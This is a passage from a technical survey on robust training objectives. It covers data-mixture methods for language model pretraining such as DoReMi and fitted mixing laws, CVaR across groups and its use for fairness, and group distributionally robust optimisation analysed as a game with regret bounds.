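C4's share of the training text rose from 15.0% to 49.2%. All seven domains ended at similar distances from their references, and the model did better on test tasks than one trained with the original proportions. Using the full Llama 2 model's losses as the reference worked almost as well, though results on mathematics and coding were slightly worse. The method suits this case unusually well because the family's larger models made reference losses easy to obtain. A developer training a new model from scratch would have to get them elsewhere.

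### Fitted mixing laws and simple baselines

The main rival to DoReMi fits a formula, called a mixing law, to the results of many small training runs. Each run uses a different fixed mixture, and the formula then predicts the loss of mixtures that nobody has tried. One common form is

L_i = c_i + b_i exp(−Σ_j A_ij q_j)

where q_j is the share of domain j, and A_ij says how much training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. The developer chooses the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss.

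Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, showed that DoReMi's update is equivalent to assuming a linear law in which A_ij is zero unless i and j are the same domain. Under that assumption, training on the programming answers in Stack Exchange would not change the loss on GitHub. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, a public dataset with seven domains. No existing method, including DoReMi, consistently beat equal proportions, and the methods were up to 6.9 perplexity points worse. Methods tended to do worse the further their assumed values of A were from the measured ones. However, the researchers compared the methods by average perplexity, whereas DoReMi aims to reduce the largest excess loss.

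Two later comparisons on SlimPajama disagree about DoReMi. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter models and tested them on ten tasks. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) used models based on the older GPT-2 design. Both comparisons included Data Mixing Laws, which fits the exponential formula above.

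| | DoReMi | Equal proportions | Proportional to size | Data Mixing Laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 1-billion-parameter models | 8.16 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.48 |
| Task accuracy, same models, % | 36.4 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 35.3 |
| Perplexity, GPT-2 models | 3.30 | 4.13 | not given | 4.50 |

DoReMi and equal proportions score almost the same in the first row and far apart in the third, so the details of the set-up seem to matter at least as much as the method. Belenki and colleagues also took their DoReMi proportions from an earlier paper, which had used smaller proxy models and a different tokeniser, so a fresh run might have done better. Their own method reached 38.3% on the tasks when it could use validation text from similar tasks, but 35.2% when it optimised only the average loss on the training domains. That difference of about three points is larger than any gap between methods in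 the table, so the choice of objective may matter more than the method used to optimise it.

Developers who want specific abilities therefore have a reason to prefer fitted laws, which can predict performance on any set of tasks. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used one for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of domains. The paper's standard recipe takes 75 runs for 24 domains, with each run training a model of 30 million parameters, while DoReMi takes two runs of any size. After five changes to the set of domains, its mixtures improved task performance by about 12% over sampling each domain in proportion to its size.

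Unlike DoReMi, *Olmix* also limits how often training repeats the same text. On The Pile, DoReMi raised the share of YouTube subtitles from 0.42% to 5.02%, so the large model would see each subtitle about twelve times as often as before. Earlier research cited in *Olmix* found that up to four passes over the same text do little harm, but training can easily repeat a small domain more often than that.

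In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) decline to rank the methods because the published experiments differ in data, models and scoring. They still regard equal and proportional sampling as strong baselines. Their main criticism of DoReMi is that a developer must repeat the whole procedure whenever the domains, the model's design or the training settings change. DoReMi sets proportions with little compute and without target tasks, but the evidence does not show that it reliably beats baselines that need no extra compute.

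### From small models to large ones

Both DoReMi and fitted laws assume that a mixture that works well for a small model will also work well for a large one, and several results support this. In *Domain2Vec* (2025), different blends of two datasets ranked almost the same for models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. *Olmix* found a rank correlation above 0.89 between models with at least 15 million parameters and models with 1 billion, but only 0.73 when the smaller models had 1 million. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mixture for a later stage of training, found with an 8-billion-parameter model, beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion.

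*ProMix* (2026), the most direct recent test of DoReMi's approach, uses a proxy model, a reference model and group DRO to choose the proportions of data for training robots by imitation. Proportions found with a 15-million-parameter proxy improved results by 7.3% to 11.4% over equal proportions at three model sizes, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The search took 11 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for a search at full size.

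Other studies find that the best mixture changes with scale. According to *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), larger models do best with more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) used small runs to predict the best mixture for a 700-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens. That mixture beat the one that was best for a 200-million-parameter model trained on 8 billion tokens. The best mixture also depends on the amount of training text. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) excludes DoReMi from its comparisons because DoReMi optimises for a fixed amount of data and cannot predict the best mixture for a different amount.

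These findings are compatible, because a small model can sort good mixtures from bad ones even if the mixture that works best for it is not quite the best for a large model. In *ProMix*, the transferred mixture beat equal proportions, which shows that it is good but not that a search at full size would have chosen it. Transfer also depends on how the developer judges the mixtures. Belenki and colleagues found that 70-million-parameter models ranked mixtures well by their loss on one domain of web text, but much less accurately when the ranking had to be right for three broader averages at once. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) notes that few studies have systematically examined when conclusions from small models transfer to larger ones.

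Adjusting proportions during the large run, as Xia and colleagues did, avoids the question of transfer, and Chen, Miao and colleagues report in their survey that many methods from the past year work this way. Most of these methods replace the reference model with a signal from the run itself that takes less compute, such as how fast the loss on each domain is falling. A slow fall can mean either that the model needs more training on a domain or that it has little left to learn there, and the reference model was meant to distinguish these two cases.

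## Conditional value-at-risk across groups

Using excess loss keeps an inherently hard group from receiving most of the weight, but it requires a good reference model. A developer without one can instead limit each group's weight, usually with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance.

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of a list of losses is the average of the worst fraction α of them. Suppose ten examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 3.0. At α = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two largest, 2.1. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter contains two and a half examples, so the loss of 0.8 counts half and CVaR is (3.0 + 1.2 + 0.4)/2.5 = 1.84. In finance, the loss at the edge of the worst fraction, 0.8 when α = 0.25, is called the value-at-risk.

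An adversary who reweights the examples can reach the same value. Each example starts with a weight of 0.1, and the adversary may multiply any weight by at most 1/α. At α = 0.25, no weight can exceed 0.4. The adversary maximises the weighted average loss by putting 0.4 on the largest loss, 0.4 on the second largest and the remaining 0.2 on the third, which again gives 1.84.

### Capping the weight of each group

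With groups, the starting share is the prevalence p_g, so the cap on each group's weight is p_g/α. The adversary's problem is

maximise over q: Σ q_g L_g, with 0 ≤ q_g ≤ p_g/α and Σ q_g = 1

and training looks for the model that makes this maximum smallest. In the running example, with prevalences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5, the caps at α = 0.25 are 2.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The hardest group gets its full 0.4, the middle group takes the remaining 0.6, and the objective is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.96. The second model from that example, with losses of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, scores 0.72.

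| α | Caps | Weights | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 2.8, 0.8, 0.4 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 7, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.50 | 0.90 |

At α = 1 the caps add up to 1, so the adversary must set each group's weight to its cap, and the objective is the ERM average. When α is at most the smallest prevalence, every cap is at least 1 and the objective is group DRO. The second model scores better at any α below 0.9, so lowering α slightly from 1 is enough to change which model is best.

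The caps also determine which test data the guarantee covers. If no group is more than 1/α times as common in the test data as in training, the model's expected test loss is at most its CVaR. Equivalently, as Oren and colleagues describe it, a share α of the training data must match the test mixture, while the rest can differ.

This condition gives very rare groups little protection. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so at α = 0.25 their weight cannot exceed 4.7%. A developer would have to lower α to 0.047 for the group to be able to reach a quarter of the weight, its share under balanced sampling.

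### The average of the k worst groups

Soma and colleagues describe a version that gives every group the same cap, regardless of prevalence. If the cap is 1/k, the adversary puts weight 1/k on each of the k groups with the highest losses, and the objective is their average loss. For k = 2 in the running example, this is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. Setting k = 1 gives group DRO, while setting k to the number of groups gives the plain average of the group losses, which is 0.77, compared with the ERM average of 0.41.

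Caps based on prevalence suit a developer who expects the test proportions to stay within some factor of the training proportions. Equal caps are better when the training proportions are an accident of data collection, or when every group matters in its own right, as hospitals or demographic groups may.

With equal caps, the objective depends more on how finely the developer divides the data than it does with prevalence caps. Suppose the developer splits the hardest group in the example into two halves, each with a loss of 1.5. With prevalence caps at α = 0.25, each half can take a weight of 0.2, so their total weight stays at 0.4 and the objective at 0.96. With equal caps and k = 2, the two halves take all the weight, and the objective rises from 1.05 to 1.5. The developer therefore has to reconsider k whenever the list of groups changes.

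Both kinds of cap limit the damage from a group that no model can fit, such as one whose labels are mostly wrong. The smoothed objective described earlier lacks this protection because its weights keep growing with the loss. Raising the hardest group's loss from 1.5 to 15 would increase its smoothed weight at η = 0.5 from 0.463 to 0.999, while its CVaR weight at α = 0.25 would stay at 0.4.

A cap does not remove an outlier group, which still gets as much weight as the cap allows. As Soma and colleagues point out, the method relies on there being few outlier groups compared with k, the number of groups that share the weight. With k = 2, a single outlier group would still get half the weight.

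*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested equal caps on 20 synthetic distributions whose correct classifiers were nearly the same. The labels were right 60% of the time in one distribution and 85% to 95% of the time in the others. Group DRO put all its weight on the noisy distribution. Its loss there was about 0.06 lower than that of a model trained to minimise the average loss on the worst three distributions, but its loss on the other 19 was about 0.12 higher on average.

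When two-fifths of the labels are wrong, no model can have an average loss below 0.67 on that distribution, so group DRO could do little to lower the loss there. Much of its extra loss elsewhere probably comes from overly cautious predicted probabilities, since the correct classifiers are so similar. If so, the gap in accuracy could be small. The researchers also built the data around a single outlier, the situation the cap handles best.

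The two-source example of Mohri, Sivek and Suresh works the same way. The sources are equal in size, so at α = 0.75 the noisy one can receive at most two-thirds of the weight. The best prediction is then 2/3, between ERM's 3/4 and group DRO's 1/2.

### Finding the weights

For known losses, a greedy rule gives the adversary's best weights. It ranks the groups from the highest loss to the lowest and gives each one its cap until the total reaches 1, with the last group taking whatever is left. No other choice does better, because moving weight from a group to one with a lower loss can only reduce the weighted sum. (The example that Oren and colleagues give in a footnote has prevalences that add up to 1.1. Changing the middle one from 0.8 to 0.7 corrects it and leaves the weights as printed.)

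Oren and colleagues sample sentences in the training proportions and multiply each model step by q_g/p_g. This multiplier is 0 or 1/α for every group except the one that takes the leftover weight; in the running example at α = 0.25, the multipliers are 0, 3 and 4. At any moment, the model therefore learns from only about a fraction α of the data.

A gradual update can also satisfy the caps. Soma et al. and Zhang et al. keep the multiplicative rule, then replace the result with the closest set of weights, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, that satisfies the caps. To do this, they reduce any weight above its cap to the cap and scale up the others so that the weights sum to 1, repeating if this pushes another weight over its cap. In the running example, the first step at η_q = 0.5 gave weights of 0.242, 0.295 and 0.463. With a cap of 0.4 on the hardest group, they become 0.270, 0.330 and 0.4.

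Another way to compute CVaR does without the adversary. It uses a threshold t:

CVaR = minimum over t of t + (1/α) Σ p_g max(L_g − t, 0)

In the running example at α = 0.25, the expression is 1.04 at t = 0.2, 0.96 at t = 0.6 and 1.2 at t = 1. Raising t increases the first term at a rate of 1 and lowers the second at a rate of P/α, where P is the total prevalence of the groups with losses above t. The expression is therefore smallest where P drops to α or below, which happens here at t = 0.6, as P falls from 0.3 to 0.1.

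Williamson and Menon (2019) train with this form in *Fairness risk measures*. They optimise the model and the number t together, and the problem is convex if the losses are convex. Groups with a loss below t have no effect on the model.

A minibatch gives only a rough estimate of L_g, which is an average over a whole group. Replacing negative values of L_g − t with zero then biases the sum upwards, because underestimates no longer fully cancel overestimates. Suppose three-quarters of a group's examples have a loss of 0 and the rest a loss of 2. The group's loss is 0.5, so with t = 0.6 it should contribute nothing. If a batch contains one example from the group, the expected value of the estimated max(L_g − t, 0) is 0.35. With four examples it is 0.13, and with a hundred about 0.005.

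The gradients have the same bias, because the group affects the model only in batches that contain its hard examples. Averaging over more batches does not remove this bias, which is why Oren and colleagues rejected the threshold form. With the weights held fixed, Σ q_g L_g is a weighted sum, and the minibatch errors in its gradient cancel out on average. Noisy losses can still produce the wrong weights, which is why the long-run averages described earlier are used.

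### Groups or single examples

With only one example per group in each batch, the biased calculation amounts to example-level CVaR, which treats every training example as its own group. This version needs no group labels and covers every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, including unlabelled ones. At the same α, it is never lower than CVaR across groups, because the adversary can choose the highest-loss examples within each group.

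Example-level CVaR is often too pessimistic because it can upweight any examples, regardless of group. Suppose 2% of the examples in every group have wrong labels and a loss of 5. They contribute 0.1 to each group's loss, so they do not change which groups rank highest. But example-level CVaR at α = 0.1 would give them 20% of the weight. *DORO* (2021) addresses this by assuming that some fraction of the training data are outliers.

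Minimising example-level CVaR can also give the same model as ERM, as Hu and colleagues found for other ways of reweighting single examples. If the loss is 0 or 1 and a model's error rate e is below α, its CVaR is e/α, so the model with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR.

### Topic CVaR

Oren and colleagues compared the two levels in experiments on language models. Their method, topic CVaR, combines capped topic weights with a baselined loss, which subtracts an estimate of each topic's inherent difficulty. They wanted a model that predicts Yelp reviews well even when most of its training text is news.

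The researchers kept 500,000 Yelp sentences in every training set and varied the amount of newswire text. To make reviews 10% of the total, they added 4.5 million news sentences. Since the number of reviews never changed, any loss of performance on reviews came from the added news. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a clustering method, assigned each sentence to one of ten topics without using its source. The researchers chose ten topics because that number gave stable clusters of similar sentences. The ERM and CVaR models had the same transformer design and the same training settings, which the researchers had tuned for ERM on Yelp.

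The ERM model's perplexity on reviews improved as added news reduced the share of reviews in the training data from 100% to 70%, but worsened sharply once the share dropped below 40%. With 10% reviews, perplexity was 11 points higher than after training on reviews alone. Stopping ERM early, at the point of best performance on held-out reviews, made little difference.

When reviews made up 10% of the training text, topic CVaR lowered perplexity by 5.5 points, recovering about half of the 11 points lost. It matched ERM when the training text was all reviews. It also came close to a version that used the true source of each sentence instead of the discovered topics, so the imperfect clusters made little difference here.

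Topic CVaR also lowered the same models' perplexity on TripAdvisor hotel reviews by up to 4 points. Hotel and restaurant reviews both discuss service, but hotel reviews discuss rooms and location more. The CVaR guarantee does not cover this test, because no mixture of the training topics matches hotel reviews exactly.

Removing the topics greatly increased perplexity. With example-level CVaR at α = 0.2, it was above 80 for every mixture, including the one with no news. Oren and colleagues attribute this to the fifth of sentences with the highest loss, which can consist of garbled text unlike anything in the test data. Removing the baseline did less harm, but training then concentrated on the newswire, and the model became less robust as the share of news grew.

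The choice of α mattered less than either of these components. A poor choice raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points. Always using α = 0.2 beat ERM when reviews were scarce, but raised perplexity by 2 points when there was no news. With 10% reviews, every α tested beat ERM, and perplexity worsened roughly in proportion to the error in α.

Small values of α made training unstable, so the researchers changed the algorithm in three ways. They never trained with α below 0.2, even when reviews made up less than a fifth of the data. They kept every multiplier q_g/p_g at 0.1 or above, so that no topic dropped out completely. They also replaced the plain average of past losses with a moving average. The 5.5-point gain at 10% reviews therefore came from training with α = 0.2, although in theory α should be 0.1 for that mixture.

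Topic CVaR gave higher probability than ERM to typical review sentences about food and service. ERM did better on the Yelp sentences that read like news, such as one about an accident that ended in an ambulance ride, and on common newswire sentences. Topic CVaR thus improved on reviews partly by doing worse on news, a trade-off the method is designed to make when the developer does not know which kind of text will matter.

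### CVaR as a measure of fairness

Williamson and Menon arrived at CVaR across groups by starting from fairness. They call a model perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss, and they measure unfairness by how much the group losses vary. Their training objective is the mean loss plus a measure of this deviation. CVaR fits this form if the deviation is defined as CVaR minus the mean. At α = 0.25, the first model in the running example has a mean loss of 0.41 and a deviation of 0.55, while the second has a mean of 0.42 and a deviation of 0.30. The second is therefore much fairer by this measure, with almost the same average loss.

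They list seven conditions that a fairness measure should meet. One is that an unequal set of group losses must score worse than its mean. Another, monotonicity, is that the score must not get worse when some groups' losses fall and no group's rises. CVaR meets all seven, but the obvious alternative of adding the standard deviation to the mean does not. Suppose two groups both have a loss of 0.5, and the loss of the smaller one, with 10% of the data, drops to 0.1. The mean falls to 0.46, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.12, so the score goes from 0.50 to 0.58 although nobody is worse off. (The paper attributes the failure to a lack of convexity. The standard deviation is in fact convex, and monotonicity is the condition it breaks.)

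The two extremes of α correspond to well-known principles of justice. A very small α gives the maximin principle of John Rawls, which judges an arrangement by its worst-off members. At α = 1, with all groups weighted equally, the result is John Harsanyi's principle of the impartial observer, who cares about the average. (Williamson and Menon use α for the fraction left out, so their values run the other way. Their formula for the average of the worst groups also counts nα of n groups where it should count n(1 − α).)

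Concentrating on the worst groups reduced both unfairness and accuracy in tests with linear classifiers on synthetic data and the Adult income data. Williamson and Menon describe the trade-off as reasonable compared with a standard classifier and an earlier fairness method.

Like group DRO, CVaR has the weakness that it ignores every group whose loss is below the threshold. At α = 0.25 in the running example, the majority group's loss could rise from 0.2 to 0.6 without changing the objective. One remedy, used in two recent works, is to minimise a weighted average of the ordinary mean and CVaR. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) applies this combination to the units of a system to keep their risks similar. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) uses it for classifiers. An equal mix in the running example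 gives weights of 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25, so the majority group keeps half its original weight.

The classification paper also describes adding only the amounts by which group losses exceed the mean. This avoids the problem with the standard deviation, as long as the added term has a weight of at most 1. The framework in both papers also allows a risk measure such as CVaR to replace the average loss within each group. The score would then reflect the hardest examples in a group as well as the hardest groups, but it would be more sensitive to wrong labels.

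Soma and colleagues propose a more general family of objectives that rank the group losses and give each rank a fixed weight, with larger weights for higher losses. If each weight is far larger than the next, minimising the objective reduces the largest group loss first, then the second largest, and so on, so groups outside the worst few still count.

In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) propose also using CVaR to evaluate a finished model. An average over several groups is less sensitive to chance than a maximum. In the earlier illustration with 64 equally good groups of 25 examples, the highest estimated loss was almost 0.5 too high on average, while the average of the eight highest would be about 0.3 too high.

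### What α costs in certainty

A low CVaR on the training data does not guarantee a low CVaR on new data. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, prove limits on the difference for a family of measures that includes CVaR across groups. For losses between 0 and 1, one of their bounds says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true CVaR exceeds the training CVaR by no more than

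√( Σ π_g [K + log(2m√n_g / δ)] / (2α n_g) )

Here m is the number of groups, n_g is the number of examples in group g, and K measures how far training has moved the model from a starting point chosen without these data. Each group's cap is a multiple of its reference weight π_g, which equals the group's prevalence in the standard version and 1/m with equal caps.

The bound loosens as α falls or as groups get smaller. Setting K to zero gives the smallest value the formula allows, which for Waterbirds at 95% confidence is 0.12 with prevalence caps at α = 0.25. With equal caps at the same α, each of the four groups could take all the weight, so the objective is group DRO and the bound rises to 0.30. The difference comes mostly from the 56 waterbirds on land, because a group's small size loosens the bound more when the group can take more weight.

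Atbir and colleagues also trained small neural networks to minimise the bound itself. They used four datasets with very unequal class sizes, including one for detecting oil spills in which 4% of the examples belong to the rarer class, and treated each class as a group. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.9 brought the classes' error rates closer together in some cases and moved them further apart in others, so a smaller α did not reliably make them more equal. They repeated each experiment only three times, but the results are enough reason to check the group errors when choosing α.

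### Choosing α

A developer cannot choose α by minimising the objective, because raising α tightens the caps and so CVaR is always lowest at α = 1, where training is ERM. The bound of Atbir and colleagues has the same problem, and in their experiments the α with the tightest bound did not give the best classification score.

The most direct way to choose α is to decide how far the group proportions might shift. If a group with prevalence p_g might reach a share s_g of the test data, the cap on its weight, p_g/α, must be at least s_g, so α can be at most p_g/s_g. For example, a group that makes up 10% of the training data and might make up 40% of the test data requires α to be 0.25 or less. α is then set to the smallest such ratio across all groups. If this value is close to the smallest prevalence, CVaR offers little beyond group DRO.

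When the likely shifts are unknown, a developer can create artificial ones. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes a method for a broader class of uncertainty sets. The developer sorts the training examples by the value to be predicted and divides them into groups of equal size. The developer then trains models with different amounts of robustness on a new dataset made from these groups, and compares their losses on a held-out fifth of each group. The result is useful only if the artificial shifts resemble those that occur in practice.

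The amount of data also limits how small α can be. At α = 0.2, only about 100 of the 500 sentences in each of Oren and colleagues' minibatches would carry most of the weight, and at α = 0.02 only about 10 would. Their results suggest a moderate value such as 0.2 for large text collections, since performance was 2 points worse when there was no shift but 5.5 points better when reviews were scarce. That evidence comes from one pair of text sources and from models that are small by current standards.

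With equal caps, k should be well above the number of groups whose labels the developer distrusts. If two of twenty groups are suspect, k = 5 still allows them 40% of the weight, while k = 10 limits them to 20%. A larger k also weakens the protection for a single group that is rare but correctly labelled, because the developer cannot tell it from a mislabelled group by its training loss. Checking a sample of labels in the highest-loss groups would show whether they need a lower cap or more weight.

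## Training as a game between a model and a group-choosing adversary

Whether or not the group weights are capped, training is a zero-sum game between the model and an adversary, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model's update changes θ to lower the weighted loss L(θ, q) = Σ q_g L_g(θ), and the adversary's update changes the group weights q to raise it. Most proofs that group DRO converges start from this game, and they also show which of their assumptions neural networks violate.

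### The saddle point

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and two groups with losses θ² and 2(1 − θ)². The first group's loss is lowest at θ = 0 and the second's at θ = 1. With equal weights, training minimises ½θ² + (1 − θ)², which gives θ = 2/3. The first group then has the worst loss, 0.444, compared with 0.222 for the second.

The larger of the two losses is smallest where they are equal. Setting θ² = 2(1 − θ)² gives θ = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586, and both losses are then 0.343. The weights that make the model choose this θ follow from setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero:

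2qθ − 4(1 − q)(1 − θ) = 0

where q is the weight on the first group. At θ = 0.586 the solution is q = 0.586 as well, a coincidence of these particular losses.

This pair is a saddle point, because neither player can do better by changing alone. Both groups have a loss of 0.343, so the weighted loss is 0.343 whatever weights the adversary chooses. If θ changes while the weights stay fixed, the weighted loss rises, to 0.354 at θ = 0.5 and 0.352 at θ = 2/3.

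The result is also the same whichever player commits first. If the adversary chooses q first, the model minimises the weighted loss by setting θ = 2(1 − q)/(2 − q), which gives a loss of 2q(1 − q)/(2 − q). This loss is 0.333 with equal weights and reaches its maximum of 0.343 at q = 0.586. If the model chooses θ first, the adversary puts all its weight on the group with the larger loss, and the lowest loss the model can guarantee is again 0.343.

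In general a player never loses by moving second, so

max over q of min over θ of L(θ, q) ≤ min over θ of max over q of L(θ, q)

The minimax theorem guarantees that the two sides are equal when the losses are continuous and convex and the allowed parameters form a closed, bounded, convex set. Without convexity they can differ. In the earlier counterexample with parameters θ₁, θ* and θ₂, the model can limit the loss to 0.6 by choosing θ* if it moves first, but the adversary can guarantee a loss of only 0.5 if it moves first, so the game has no saddle point. The two values become equal if the model is allowed to randomise, because choosing between θ₁ and θ₂ by coin toss for each prediction gives an expected loss of 0.5 on both data points.

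### From regret to a guarantee

If the model and the adversary each give their best reply to the other, they may never settle. Suppose that in the example with losses θ² and 2(1 − θ)², the adversary always puts all its weight on the group that last had the higher loss. When the first group has all the weight, the model's best reply is θ = 0, where the second group's loss is 2. The weight then moves to the second group and the best reply becomes θ = 1, where the first group's loss is 1, so the weight moves back.

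Regret measures what is wrong with this adversary. It compares a player's total result over T rounds with that of the best single choice in hindsight, against the same moves by the other player:

R_θ = Σ_t L(θ_t, q_t) − min over θ of Σ_t L(θ, q_t)

R_q = max over q of Σ_t L(θ_t, q) − Σ_t L(θ_t, q_t)

In the cycle, the adversary collects a weighted loss of 0 in every round because the model has always just adapted to the adversary's weights. If the adversary had kept its weight on the second group, it would have collected 1 on average. Its average regret is therefore 1, however long the game lasts. A no-regret algorithm has average regret that shrinks towards zero.

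If both players use no-regret algorithms, the average of the models from all the rounds is close to optimal. Soma and colleagues give a short proof. Let θ̄ and q̄ be the averages of the parameters and the group weights over the T rounds, and let V be the smallest worst-group loss any model can reach.

1. The losses are convex, so the loss of the averaged model is at most the average of the models' losses. Hence max over q of L(θ̄, q) is at most max over q of (1/T) Σ_t L(θ_t, q).
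2. By the definition of R_q, that last quantity equals (1/T) Σ_t L(θ_t, q_t) + R_q/T.
3. By the definition of R_θ, the sum (1/T) Σ_t L(θ_t, q_t) equals min over θ of (1/T) Σ_t L(θ, q_t), plus R_θ/T.
4. L is linear in q, so (1/T) Σ_t L(θ, q_t) = L(θ, q̄), which is at most max over q of L(θ, q). The minimum in step 3 is therefore at most V.

Putting the steps together gives

max over g of L_g(θ̄) − V ≤ (R_θ + R_q)/T

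The left side is the error of the averaged model, and the right side is the sum of the two average regrets. The inequality also holds for the best-reply cycle. The model's average regret in that cycle is −0.333, so the right side is 0.667, while the averaged model, θ̄ = 0.5, has a worst loss of 0.5 and an error of 0.157. But the right side never shrinks, so the inequality does not imply that playing longer will reduce the error.

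With gradual updates, the average regret per round does shrink. Let D be the diameter of the set of allowed parameters, G the steepest slope of the loss and M its largest value. Over T rounds, gradient descent with a suitable step size has a total regret of at most GD√T. The multiplicative weight update, or Hedge, has a total regret of at most M√(2T log m) if it receives all m group losses in every round. With GD = M = 1 and four groups, the error after 10,000 rounds is at most (1 + 1.67)/100 = 0.027, and halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

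Solving such games by running two learning algorithms against each other dates from the 1990s. In 2009, a decade before group DRO was applied to neural networks, Nemirovski and colleagues treated minimising the largest of several expected losses as a saddle-point problem. Their method draws one example from every group in each round. Zhang, Bai and colleagues showed that, for group DRO with m groups, the method's error after T rounds is at most of order √(log m / T), so reaching an error of ε takes about m log m / ε² examples in total.

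### One group at a time

Drawing from every group in every round is burdensome when there are many groups. If the program draws from only one group in a round, the adversary sees only that group's loss. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine just played. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that looks best against trying the others.

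GDRO-EXP3, proposed by Soma and colleagues and named after a standard bandit algorithm, samples a group with probabilities q in each round, takes an unscaled gradient step and multiplies that group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ/q_g). After the last round, it returns the average of all the θ's.

The recorded loss is ℓ/q_g for the drawn group and 0 for the others. It equals the true loss on average, but individual values vary widely. The adversary's regret grows with this variation, as measured by the sum over groups h of q_h times the squared recorded loss. This sum is at most M² when the adversary observes every group's loss. When the adversary observes only one, the expected value is the sum of the squared losses, which can reach mM². The regret therefore rises from order √(T log m) to order √(mT log m).

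GDRO-TINF removes the logarithm by changing how weights depend on past losses. It updates the drawn group by

q_g ← q_g / (1 − η_q ℓ/√q_g)²

and then restores the sum to 1 by adding the same number to 1/√q_g for every group. (The published formula has √q_g in this last step where it needs 1/√q_g.) Finding that number takes a few steps of Newton's method. The update also requires η_q ℓ to stay below √q_g, since otherwise the denominator passes through zero.

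Under GDRO-EXP3, a group's weight falls exponentially as its recorded total drops behind the leader's. Under GDRO-TINF, it falls more slowly, roughly as the inverse square of the gap. Suppose one group holds nearly all the weight and another trails it by 10/η_q. GDRO-EXP3 gives the trailing group a weight of about 0.00005, or one draw in 22,000 rounds, while GDRO-TINF gives it about 0.008, or one draw in 121. GDRO-TINF would therefore detect a rise in that group's loss much sooner.

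### The published bounds compared

The table gives the published bounds on expected error after T examples, without constant factors, and the number of examples they imply for an error of 0.01 when GD = M = 1.

| | Bound on the error | Examples, 4 groups | Examples, 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | m √((G²D² + M² log m)/T) | 382,000 | 560 million |
| GDRO-EXP3 | √((G²D² + M² m log m)/T) | 65,000 | 4.6 million |
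| GDRO-TINF | √((G²D² + M² m)/T) | 50,000 | 1.0 million |

The original bound grows in proportion to the number of groups, and the later bounds grow roughly with the square root of that number. The difference is modest for Waterbirds, which has four groups, but large when an algorithm creates a hundred groups.

Some of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from the proof for the original algorithm, which assumes that the adversary's squared records take their largest possible value, m²M², in every round. The average of the same term over the uniform choice of group is at most mM², which would bring the adversary's regret down to the level of GDRO-EXP3. Uniform sampling does have a real disadvantage for the model. When one group has nearly all the weight, the model takes a large step in one round out of m and almost none in the others, so the mean squared size of its steps is up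 to m times as large.

Soma and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the last row by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses a problem that is hard only because the learner has to check every group. Let θ lie between 0 and 1. In m − 1 of the groups, the loss is δ(1 − θ) plus the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1. In the remaining group, it is δθ plus a coin toss. If all the coins are fair, the best choice is θ = 1/2. If one coin among the m − 1 comes up 1 with probability 1/2 + δ, the best choice is θ = 1. For any θ, the worst expected loss over the groups is at least δ/4 above the optimum in one of these two cases. With δ = 0.1, θ = 3/4 gives 0.575 when the coins are fair, where 0.55 is possible, and 0.625 when one is biased, where 0.6 is possible.

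To choose well, the learner must find out whether a biased coin exists. Detecting a bias of δ takes about 1/δ² tosses, and the biased coin could belong to any of the m − 1 groups, so the learner needs about m/δ² tosses in total.

Experiments on convex problems largely agree with the ordering. Soma and colleagues trained linear classifiers with all three algorithms on the Adult income data, divided into six groups by race and gender. The error fell roughly as 1/√T for each, and both new algorithms were faster than the original. On synthetic data with 500 parameters and 10, 50 or 100 groups, their lead grew with the number of groups, but GDRO-EXP3 did better than GDRO-TINF despite its weaker bound. These tests replaced plain EXP3 with a stabilised variant, EXP3P, because the plain version's regret varies too much from run to run.

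### Players that react to each other

Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out a gap in the proof of the bound for GDRO-TINF. The regret analysis compares the adversary with any fixed weights chosen before the game starts. But a model's error is its loss under the worst weights for that model, which depend on the random draws used to train it. A bound that holds for every fixed choice of weights may therefore not hold for the worst weights. Similarly, if a hundred people each toss a fair coin a hundred times, any person named in advance expects 50 heads, but the luckiest will have around 62 or 63.

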